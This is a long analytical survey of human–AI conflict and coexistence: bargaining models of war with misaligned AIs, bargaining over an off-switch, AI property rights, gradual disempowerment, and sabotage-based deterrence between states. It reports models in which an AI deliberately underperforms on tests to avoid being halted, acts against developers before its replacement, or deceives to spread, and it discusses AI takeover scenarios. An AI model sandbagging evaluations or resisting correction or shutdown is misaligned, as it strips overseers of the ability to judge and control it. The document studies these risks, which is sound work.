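If the AIs' chance of winning a war, p, is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AIs a share between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from a war. The range is as wide as the two losses added together, so it exists whenever fighting would cause any loss.

This result assumes only that the odds have a true value that both sides know, that neither side likes gambling, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks indivisible prizes are rarely the real obstacle, because the parties can add money to the deal or take turns. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

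The formula guarantees that a deal exists, but not that it is good for humans. If p is 0.99 and a war would cost the AIs only 0.001, they will refuse any share below 0.989, so humans can get at most 1.1%. Humans may have to settle for less, because they would accept 0.5% if the war would cost them 0.005, and would give up everything rather than fight if it would cost them 0.01 or more.

| AIs' chance of winning | Cost of war to the AIs | The most humans can get |
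|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| 99.99% | 0.00001 | 0.011% |

One per cent of a much richer world might be more than humanity has today, but whether people could live on it depends on how the AIs' economy affects the price of food and land.

Goldstein accepts that strategic models are of little use near the bottom of this table. People who step on an anthill don't negotiate with the ants, because the ants can't retaliate in any way that matters. He therefore confines his analysis to AIs of roughly human power, which could fight a war and could lose it. How long AIs would stay in that range depends on the speed of the takeoff, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave barely enough time to start negotiating.

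### Disagreeing about who would win

The range of possible deals can disappear if both sides are too confident of winning. Suppose the AIs put their chance of winning at 0.6 and humans put their own at 0.7, with costs of 0.1 each as before. The AIs then demand at least 0.5 and humans at least 0.6, which adds up to 1.1 when there is only 1 to share. No deal is possible when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war.

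Goldstein calls this an information failure and expects it to be unusually likely between humans and AIs. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so there is no record to learn from. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war, and researchers still understand little about how AI systems arrive at their plans. Weapons designed to kill people may not work against software. Humans may also be overconfident, because many of them doubt that AIs will ever be more than obedient tools, and a government certain of winning sees no reason to negotiate.

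The two sides could share what they know, but each has reasons to bluff, and sometimes telling the truth would give away an advantage. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew far more than Russia's about the balance of forces in north-east Asia. Russia refused to make real concessions because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. As Fearon explains, the Japanese couldn't correct this belief without revealing how they planned to win. An AI that planned to win by exploiting an unknown flaw in a power grid's software would have the same problem, because it could prove its strength only by showing people what to repair.

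Even an AI that wished humans well might hide its abilities. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models developers who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Such an AI does better by deliberately underperforming on tests as long as what it gives up by doing so is worth less to it than continuing to run, multiplied by the chance that it won't be caught. If the tests catch half of all such attempts, for example, an AI will underperform whenever the resulting loss is less than half of what it would lose by being halted. Good and bad AIs both do this, so underperforming isn't evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni concludes that developers shouldn't decide whether to halt an AI based on capability alone.

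Goldstein wants governments to measure AI abilities better and to study what a war with AIs would be like. He and Kirk-Giannini gave nearly the opposite advice about rival AIs, but the AIs in their model couldn't make deals.

### A deal that the AIs will outgrow

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight one if those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two periods, with one unit of resources in each. If the sides go to war, each loses 0.1 units for every period that remains, and the winner keeps all the resources from then on. Humans would win with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second.

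Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to humans. If they wait, a war in the second period will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so they will have to accept even an offer of nothing. In the first period, the AIs can offer at most the whole unit, so peace is worth at most 1.0 to humans. Since this is less than 1.4, they attack.

Both sides would do better with a binding agreement. If humans received 0.75 in each period, they would have 1.5 in total and the AIs would have 0.5, compared with the 1.4 and 0.2 they can expect from a war. The AIs would promise this in the first period, but they would have no reason to keep the promise in the second. The best terms they would accept then give humans only 0.2. Even if humans received everything in the first period, their total would be 1.2, which is less than the 1.4 they can expect from a war.

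Fearon stresses that the side growing weaker in such cases attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. He thinks this helps explain why German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly.

Small changes to the example show what makes such a war likely.

| What changes | Value to humans of fighting now | Most that peace can give them |
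|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Humans' chance later is 0.6 instead of 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Humans' chance now is 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| War costs each side 0.4 a period instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Humans have the most reason to attack while they are strong, about to become weak, and able to win with few losses. If they are already weak, they will sign a peace agreement with AIs, so such an agreement is poor evidence that humans are safe.

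A longer future makes the problem worse. With ten periods left instead of two, humans would need 0.7 units in the first period to match what fighting is worth to them in that period, plus nine times the amount by which their odds are about to fall. The AIs have only one unit to offer, so they can make up for a fall of at most about 3 percentage points per period. They could keep the peace if their power rose slowly, but not if it rose suddenly.

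Goldstein expects AI capabilities to rise suddenly. More data and computing power improve AI systems in a fairly predictable way, but some abilities appear abruptly, and AIs that improve AIs could speed up progress. He therefore suggests capping how fast AI capabilities may grow and not using AIs to improve AIs.

History suggests that a coming loss of power is not enough to cause a war. In 1945 the United States could expect the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb eventually, but it did not attack while it still had a monopoly. The example also assumes that humans see the shift coming and act together, and people who depend on AI for their work and profits may be slow to do so. If they failed to act, they would avoid the war but have to live with the peace that the model predicts for the second period.

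An AI can also be the side losing power. If it knows that its developers will soon replace it with a newer version, it may act against them before then, even if it isn't certain that its plan will work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues raise this possibility in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They also expect any bargain between humans and an AI bent on preserving itself to last only until the AI is able to take over. In their view, agreements hold when neither side can be sure of winning, as between two countries that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons. They see no reason to expect such a balance with a superintelligence, so they conclude that people should either not build superintelligent agents or first find a way to make them safe by design.

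In Fearon's model, a peaceful deal exists however uneven the odds of winning are, so a lack of balance doesn't by itself lead to war. But it leaves the weaker side with poor terms and no way to hold the stronger side to them. For humans, this is the most important part of the argument by Bengio and colleagues.

### Bargaining over the off-switch

Some deals would change who is stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

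The things humans and AIs would most want to bargain over are like those islands. An AI would want the right to improve itself, and humans would want to be able to switch it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, since even a limited right to self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger in the next round of bargaining.

This may be too pessimistic about self-improvement. Fearon finds that such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the odds a lot. Computing power comes in small units, so humans could grant an AI a little more each month in return for something of equal value, and stop if it broke its side of the deal. Similarly, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours gain some too, so that they wouldn't attack. An off-switch is harder to divide, because a switch that works only some of the time gives an AI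 a reason to wait for a moment when it doesn't work.

A large advantage in striking first can also rule out any deal. Suppose the AIs would win with probability 0.75 if they attacked first but 0.45 if humans did, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total value at stake by fighting. The AIs would then attack unless they got at least 0.65 of that value, while humans would rather attack than let the AIs have more than 0.55. Fearon doubts that cases like this are common among states, since the powers that went to war in 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Hacking may come closer, because a secret security flaw is most useful before the other side finds it.

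### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause, missing focal points, affects how destructive a war would become. Two enemies usually both prefer a limited war to a total one, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Goldstein assigns each side a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

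The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on boundaries that both can see without discussion, such as a coastline, a ban on gas or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These focal points work because both sides have something similar at stake. AIs have no civilians whom humans could spare in return for the sparing of their own, and a ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. AIs' data centres may also be inside human cities.

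Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing symmetry, perhaps by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. The list would deter an AI only if losing the cluster hurt it, and the loss might do little harm to an AI with copies elsewhere. Humans and AIs can talk, though, so they can agree on limits more easily than enemies who have to guess. And if both sides expect a war to be total, they expect it to do more damage. In Fearon's formula, greater expected damage widens the range of deals both sides would accept, so the lack of limits might make a war less likely as well as more terrible.

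### Property and contracts for AIs

The lawyer Peter Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that under present law humans and misaligned AIs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other first. They propose giving both sides more to lose by granting AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. These rights would allow a long series of small trades, and a side that attacked would forfeit the later ones. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries grant to animals, would do little for human safety because it would give an AI nothing to trade.

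Legal rights could change whether an AI does better to attack humans or trade with them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI could seize human property worth 100 in an attack that costs it 10, for a net gain of 90. Peaceful trade brings it 8 a year, and it values each year's gain 5% less than the one before. All its future trade is then worth 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160, so it does better to trade. But if it also sees a 10% chance each year that humans will shut it down, future trade is worth only about 55, and it does better to attack. Legal protection is meant to remove that fear. Humans would need a similar assurance about the AI, which courts can give only while they have some power over it.

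If the AI gained 4 a year from trade instead of 8, trade would be worth 80 to it even if it had no fear of being shut down, and it would do better to attack. The proposal therefore depends on AIs continuing to gain a lot from dealing with people. They might, even if they became better than humans at everything. An AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might prefer to pay people to look after its servers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot would not be looking for primes. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, has pointed out that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that the two can't talk. Ants could do useful work in spaces too small for human hands if people could ask them to, and AIs could easily tell humans what they wanted.

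Mohseni works out how long such trade could protect people. Suppose AIs can produce a fraction θ of their full output without human help. Human cooperation then adds 1 − θ, and AIs that care nothing for people will give humans at most that share of resources in return. If AI makes humans' resources five times as productive, humans need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. When θ is 0.7, the AIs would give up to 30%, so both sides can gain. When θ is 0.85, they would give at most 15%, leaving humans worse off than before AI, and when θ reaches 1, they would give nothing.

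This limit depends on whether the AIs need people, not on how much they can produce. Mohseni therefore urges governments to track how much the supply of chips, power and labour still relies on humans. Even while AIs need people, those that bargain hard may pay them only enough to keep them working. And a group of humans can raise its price only if the AIs can't buy the same thing from another group.

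Humans also have leverage if they can hurt the AIs, but that leverage may fade as well. If people could destroy one unit of output, they could threaten 10% of the output of AIs that produced 10 units, but only 0.1% of the output of AIs that produced 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal is therefore a way to keep the peace during a transition. It would also let AIs accumulate wealth, which they could use to buy the robots and chip factories that would end their dependence on humans. If the law still held after that, someone would have to enforce it against the AIs, and Mohseni notes that the enforcer would probably be another AI. Humans would then need to trust that AI, and the rights were supposed to avoid the need for such trust.

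### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some optimists think peace is likely even without new laws, because in nature very unequal species rarely wipe each other out. Many benefit from each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents near their young, which the wolves leave alone. Humans could kill off bees but need them to pollinate crops. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most ignore each other, as people mostly ignore plankton. If this pattern holds, a misaligned AI would most probably trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

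The number of peaceful pairs of species is weak evidence, however, because most pairs want different things. The closer comparison is with species that lived where humans wanted to live or used what humans wanted to use. Bengio and colleagues compare AI to an invasive species because companies design it to do the work that people now do. They also point out that humans are causing a mass extinction without intending to. The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, probably died out around the start of this century. Fishing gear, shipping and dams destroyed it, though hardly anyone wished it harm. Most large mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, although changes in climate may have contributed.

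Species tend to do better when a stronger partner needs them, but only as long as the need lasts. Mohseni recounts that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Cats and cattle have become numerous, and some optimists suggest that humans could flourish as the domesticated partner of a powerful AI. But humans control how cattle breed and when they die, so humans could survive in a similar arrangement without keeping any power.

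A more careful version of the argument is that an AI able to exterminate humans easily could also avoid them easily, so greater capability gives no reason to expect extermination. This would be right if the AI only wanted to be rid of a nuisance, but it fails if humans also hold something the AI wants. Suppose an attack uses 100 units of an AI's resources, avoiding humans uses 20, and the land and energy that humans use are worth 30 units to it. An attack leaves the AI 70 units worse off and avoidance only 20, so it avoids them. If greater capability cuts the resources needed for each to a tenth, avoidance uses 2 units and an attack uses 10, but the attack still wins land and energy worth 30. The AI now gains 20 units by attacking, even though an attack still uses five times as much as avoidance.

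The outcome therefore depends on how much the AI wants what humans have. Mohseni agrees that an AI that can get everything it wants elsewhere would have no reason to take anything from people. An AI could find plenty of energy in space, but it would have to start from the Earth, where mines, power stations and factories already exist. An AI with an open-ended goal could also use the Earth as well as everything else.

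An AI that cared about people might leave them enough resources, but perhaps not if it cared only a little. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to its own output. Suppose humans need a fifth of all resources. An AI that could make 10 units of output with all the resources will leave them that fifth only if it gives their welfare a weight of at least 76%. For an AI that could make 1,000 units, the required weight is 99.7%. The exact figures depend on how one measures welfare, and the required weight stops rising as the AI becomes more productive if the AI's goals can be satisfied. The weight also stays at 76% if the resources people hold become more productive as fast as the AI does, because people can then live well on a smaller share.

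An AI with limited goals would give up little by providing for people who wanted only food, homes and comfort. Matthew Barnett, who has written in favour of giving AIs more freedom, argued in 2024 that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this about people's consumption. But people who also want to be able to correct the AI are asking it to give up more, and the better their corrections work, the more the AI has to care about those people before it will accept being corrected.

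## Many competing AIs in one economy

Even if AIs stay evenly matched and never fight humanity, people could still lose their influence through ordinary competition. Hanson, who had argued in 2008 that no single AI would suddenly pull ahead, describes such a world in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines engineers who scan a person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The result, which he calls an em (short for emulation), has the person's memories and skills, and anyone with a spare computer can copy it.

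Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI has advanced much faster than he assumed, but his economic argument requires only workers that can be copied cheaply, and AI agents meet that condition as well as ems do.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson told Gizmodo that once factories can build plenty of computers for ems (brain emulations), the wage for a job falls to the rent on one computer, plus the cost of training an em divided by the number of copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job.

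Suppose 1,000 people each earn $200 a day doing a job, and employers always spend $200,000 a day on it in total, so the wage halves when the number of workers doubles. Renting a computer to run an em costs $10 a day, training costs $10,000 a day split among all the copies, and each copy wants $1 a day for itself. People leave the job when it pays less than the $50 a day they need to live.

| Copies working | People working | Daily wage | Daily cost of each copy |
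|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $200 | – |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $21 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | $50 | $14.30 |
| 10,000 | 0 | $20 | $12 |
| 17,300 | 0 | $11.60 | $11.60 |

A single copy would lose money, because it would have to earn back the whole cost of training. With a thousand copies, each earns $100 a day and costs $21, so the owner makes more copies, and so do competitors. Copying stops at about 17,300 copies, where each earns only what it costs. Employers then get 17 times as much work for the same money, and about $173,000 of the $200,000 goes to whoever owns the computers.

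In Hanson's scenario, nearly all wages are at most about four times the cost of running an em. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also finds it highly plausible that human wages will eventually fall below what people need to live, because investment can't create more land and energy. Before that, better technology might keep wages steady or even raise them, so rising wages would be weak evidence that human work will stay valuable.

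Governments could stop the fall by limiting copying. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and surveillance, which are hard to achieve. A country that limited copying on its own would pay $200 for work that cost its competitors $11.60.

Nobody rules Hanson's world as a whole. Ems live in a few crowded cities, and all the copies of one person form a clan that bargains and makes alliances with other clans. The economy doubles every few weeks because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines. Humans earn no wages and live like retirees on what they own, so Hanson advises people to own something besides their ability to work. Humans' share of the world's wealth falls, but they grow richer. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, agrees that wages would fall to subsistence and that humans would still live well, because they would own land, capital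 and vast numbers of robots.

However, a comfortable retirement doesn't give people power. Carlsmith compares their position to that of chimpanzees today, who live in a world where no single human rules. If two logging companies compete for a forest, the chimpanzees in it don't benefit from the fact that neither company can dominate the other. Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a similarly weak position if most of the most capable AIs sought power against people's wishes and also drove most economic and scientific growth.

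*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. They could still be numerous and rich, and officials could still hold their offices. Depending on AI doesn't by itself make people permanently disempowered, because they may still be able to replace it.

### Which AIs spread

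Competition could weaken human influence by changing what the AIs are like. Hendrycks, who also proposed an alliance of AIs against any would-be ruler, argues that natural selection will act on them. Selection requires only that AIs vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others.

In his example, companies give their agents goals and rules. Most tell them not to break the law, but some less responsible companies tell them not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule can do everything the others can and sometimes a little more, so they tend to earn more, and other companies copy them. Agents that deceive people could spread this way even if hardly anyone wanted them to.

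If 1% of agents have the weaker rule, and companies copy them 5% more often than the others in each generation, they will make up half of all agents after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188. Reaching half would take over 2,000 years if a generation of AIs lasted as long as a human one, but less than eight years if a new generation appeared every month.

Enforcement can reverse this. If breaking the law raises an agent's profits by 5% but costs it 50% when someone notices, doing so is profitable only if someone notices fewer than one in ten violations.

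It also matters who selects the AIs. On Econlib in 2016, Caplan objected to Hanson's book, arguing that employers would mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics content to serve. By the same reasoning, buyers would favour obedient AIs. Dog breeders have produced obedient animals, whereas rats spread through cities without anyone choosing them. Hendrycks expects the selection of AIs to become less like dog breeding, because companies will drop human checks to save money and AIs will increasingly develop the next AIs.

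His argument requires AIs to be cheaper and more reliable than people at making decisions, so that companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. It doesn't require human work to become worthless.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human workers. We have never seen institutions stop needing human workers, so it is easy to underestimate how much that need matters.

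In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and apply the law. If a government treats its people too badly, its soldiers may refuse to obey.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil. Oil states can pay for the loyalty of powerful families and the army without taxing ordinary citizens, who then have less say. If workers pay 80% of a government's taxes, a strike by half of them cuts its revenue by 40%. If AI has reduced the workers' share of taxes to 5%, the same strike cuts revenue by 2.5%.

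Competition pushes every institution in this direction. A company that checks each AI decision is slower than one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind each other. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes AI an even more attractive replacement.

Obvious remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they now depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer steer the economy, culture or the state, from the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities.

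Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts show society sliding towards disaster almost unopposed. They include feedback that worsens the slide but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the AI itself arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.

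This is a fair criticism, and Kulveit and colleagues answer it only in part, by arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But people would also have to resist early, because strikes work only while employers need workers. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so people would have the most bargaining power when they had little to complain about.

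The researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of the argument but doubts that everyone would lose. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that income which no longer goes to workers must go to the owners of capital, who are human. Because AIs can be copied, their wages might also stay near subsistence, and governments could tax any surplus. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials. He questions why a few dozen leaders would let themselves lose power if their AIs told them the truth.

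Davidson then sketches a case in which they might. AIs that don't seek power but don't quite share their owners' goals do nearly all the work and spend more than 99% of the proceeds on things people don't value. Owners who refuse to use these AIs fall behind, and many people hold ideologies that justify the waste. Countries can't agree to stop because none will let another's AI inspect its systems. Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely, and thinks people would have years to respond.

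His main objection gives little reassurance to anyone outside the small group in charge. Formal authority also does little to guarantee that the people inside that group will keep real control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects. The comparison has limits, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution. Leaders who saw their power fading might also fight to keep it.

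### How far ownership protects people

In *Life after work*, Mechanize, a company with an interest in automating jobs, expects even small savings to pay for a comfortable retirement once AI has made the world much richer. It acknowledges that people who own almost nothing might starve on wages alone.

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, is more doubtful and draws on the Industrial Revolution. Landowning aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when it began, but were minor players within one or two centuries. The fastest growth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers who started with small loans. Millidge thinks investors would struggle to buy a share of everything new, since nobody can invest in every start-up even now. Davidson replies that people could have AIs invest for them.

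Millidge's strongest point is that if AIs can own property and keep even 1% of the gains on capital that people own, they can reinvest those gains, and their share of wealth compounds. In the wage example, each copy keeps $1 of every $11.60, or about 9%. The table shows how the AIs' share changes as the world's wealth repeatedly doubles, assuming people start with all of it and everyone reinvests every gain.

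| Gains on their capital that people keep | People's share of all wealth after 10 doublings | After 30 doublings | How rich people are after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 970 times as rich |
| 91% | 63% | 25% | 650 times as rich |
| 50% | 6% | 0.02% | 58 times as rich |

Millidge thinks the owners of existing capital probably keep less than half of the value that new industries create. People's share of the world's wealth would then fall to almost nothing, even as they became much richer. Hanson also predicts this. If the economy doubled every three weeks, ten doublings would take about seven months.

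Being 58 times as rich wouldn't help people much to buy things that are in fixed supply, such as land. Total wealth would have grown about 1,000 times, and if land prices rose in proportion, people could buy only about a twentieth as much land as before. They would also have to live on their capital, whereas AIs could save nearly everything.

Less human wealth would leak to AIs if they stayed poor. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* points out that owners would give an em only the energy and computing time its task required, which would leave it little scope to rebel. It would also have little scope to save. The competition that makes human work worthless could therefore also protect human wealth, but only if it kept AI wages at subsistence.

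Owning a company is also different from running it. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects this gap to be far wider when the managers are AIs that think faster than the owners, so people might lose control of companies well before they lost their shares.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compared AIs to our children, who also take over from us, and suggested that a peaceful handover needn't be bad. This view is easier to accept for ems, which are copies of people, than for AIs that selection has made good at spreading and little else.

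### Rules the AIs need for themselves

Property rights protect people only if someone enforces them. In Hanson's picture of humans as pensioners, the AIs' own laws protect human property, and if some AIs robbed humans, other AIs might wonder who would be next. This argument doesn't assume that humans are productive, so it would apply even to people who could do no useful work.

But a legal system can protect some people and not others. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, and in 1838 the army drove the Cherokee out anyway. American property law continued to work well for the settlers who replaced them. AIs could likewise keep their promises to each other while denying humans the same protection.

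The speed of ems makes it harder to protect humans over the long term. Hanson's typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, so one year for humans is 1,000 years for ems. He guesses that the whole em era might last only a year or two. Human property would have to survive one or two thousand years of em politics, and few legal systems have protected anyone's property for that long. Hanson says that instability in em civilisation would limit how long humans could expect to live.

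*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests giving AI agents a legal form called an A-corp, a company with a human owner. It considers the objection that A-corps would accumulate wealth and speed up disempowerment, and replies that someone has to receive the returns from automation and that a human owner wouldn't want an AI to spend the company's assets on whatever it likes. This safeguard depends on the owner noticing such spending, so Millidge's point about shareholders and managers counts against it.

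### Whether competition preserves cooperation

In a December 2025 talk, Millidge was more hopeful about competition among AIs, which many people fear would destroy every value except the drive to spread. He argued that plankton have competed fiercely for a very long time without one kind taking over. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so variety returns.

In his account, competition also produced human values. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and affection and loyalty held such groups together. Anger helped too, because it made people punish cheats. Ideas such as justice later turned these habits into rules that people could teach. Competing AIs might therefore develop similar values.

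Millidge says this requires the AIs to have roughly equal power, gains from trade, a memory of who has cheated, and a limited ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them, and a much smarter AI might be able to. AIs that could read each other's thoughts might cooperate even better than people do, but they would have less need for values like trust.

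Humans would struggle to meet the first condition. Cooperation develops among parties that can help or hurt each other, and people would have little to offer or threaten once AIs did everything better. Farmers' honesty with each other when they sell cattle does not help the cattle. Several readers raised this objection in the discussion of the talk, and one noted that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge replied that cooperation may well be common among AIs but "doesn't have to involve humans".

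He thinks people can still make as many AIs as possible share at least some human values, so that the well-disposed ones have a reason to unite against the rest. People can also try to stay useful by connecting their brains directly to AI systems. A faster connection would make it easier to exchange ideas with AIs, but it wouldn't make people's neurons fire faster, and they would still be competing with workers that anyone could copy.

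## Deterrence between states by sabotage

A balance among AIs depends on how the AIs behave, but governments might be able to keep their own balance while people still control the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should finish such a project, and perhaps none will start one.

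### The ladder and the default

Rivals can spy on a project, then secretly interfere with it, for instance by corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that fails, they can openly attack its computers and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres or power supplies. After each step, the threat of the next gives the target a reason to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that they aren't advocating attacks. They claim that MAIM already describes the default situation, and that governments can only choose how orderly to make it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this claim against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, and its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and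 prepare to disrupt it, so they would need little persuading to do the same to AI projects.

In their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain such an advantage when the United States and China are only months apart, or that governments would see the danger early enough to act. At least some officials have thought about it. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama. If China were about to build AGI first, Stokes would have the United States try sabotage and cyberattacks, with missiles as the most dangerous option. No government has adopted his advice as policy.

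The default claim is also conditional, because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the threats produce a deterrence regime only if all the relevant states can sabotage one another and know it. A state that doesn't know its project is vulnerable won't hold back for fear of sabotage.

### Seeing the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so a nuclear power knows when to retaliate. But in MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no human direction. From outside, a data centre doing this looks much like one doing ordinary research.

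*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the conditions for deterrence by sabotage. Rivals must be able to monitor the red line, announce it clearly, and be both able and willing to carry out their threat. The threat must also be large enough, and the other side must respond to it as expected. The paper's example of a red line is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview arguably crossed such a line in April 2026, and a Chinese model that anyone could download matched it about five months later. A red line based on ability can therefore become outdated before governments have agreed on it.

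Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. States can also talk to each other, and in the worst case one can use a first, mild act of sabotage to signal that the other has gone too far.

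The comparison with cyberattacks is less useful than it seems, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a laboratory that gives its AIs slightly more of the research each month may never make a decision that feels like crossing a line. Its rivals then have to act on a guess about how close it is to dominance. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm and a strike would do it 20, whether or not the rival was close. Striking is then the better choice once the state thinks the chance of dominance is above 20%. If its estimates are accurate, up to four in five strikes made near that threshold will hit a project that wasn't about to succeed.

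### Whether a strike would work, and for how long

AI projects are easier to find than missile submarines. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a model, developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, that treats the resources behind a country's AI as targets. A site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts and uses 458,000 litres of cooling water. Such buildings have known addresses, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that they are too large and hot to put underground easily. Sabotage can also take little effort, because the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model during training stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

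On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages, which shows that cheap weapons can disable data centres. But these were commercial sites in countries without nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Indiana or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and a government might decide against it even if the strike was sure to work.

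Secret sabotage avoids that problem but may become harder. *Against racing to AGI* expects AI to improve surveillance, perhaps enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. States could also harden their laboratories, although this takes time away from research. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and to build large data centres far from cities. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

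A country can recover from sabotage much more easily than from a nuclear war. A sabotaged AI project can replace its chips, may have copies of its model elsewhere, and still has researchers who remember what they learned. If a state that is three months behind sets the leader back by nine months, it moves six months ahead, and the former leader now has the same reason to strike. Sabotage would have to continue for as long as both sides kept trying to get ahead, whereas nuclear deterrence has worked for decades without anyone having to carry out the threat.

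The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that if sabotage only destroys the programme, a state loses nothing extra by continuing until someone sabotages it, since giving up would also cost it the programme. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the same argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025).

As an invented example, suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and rivals have an 80% chance of successfully sabotaging the project. If sabotage only ends the project, continuing is worth 20 on average. Stopping becomes the better choice only if successful sabotage also does the state more than 25 in other harm, such as sanctions, damage to other industries or the risk of war.

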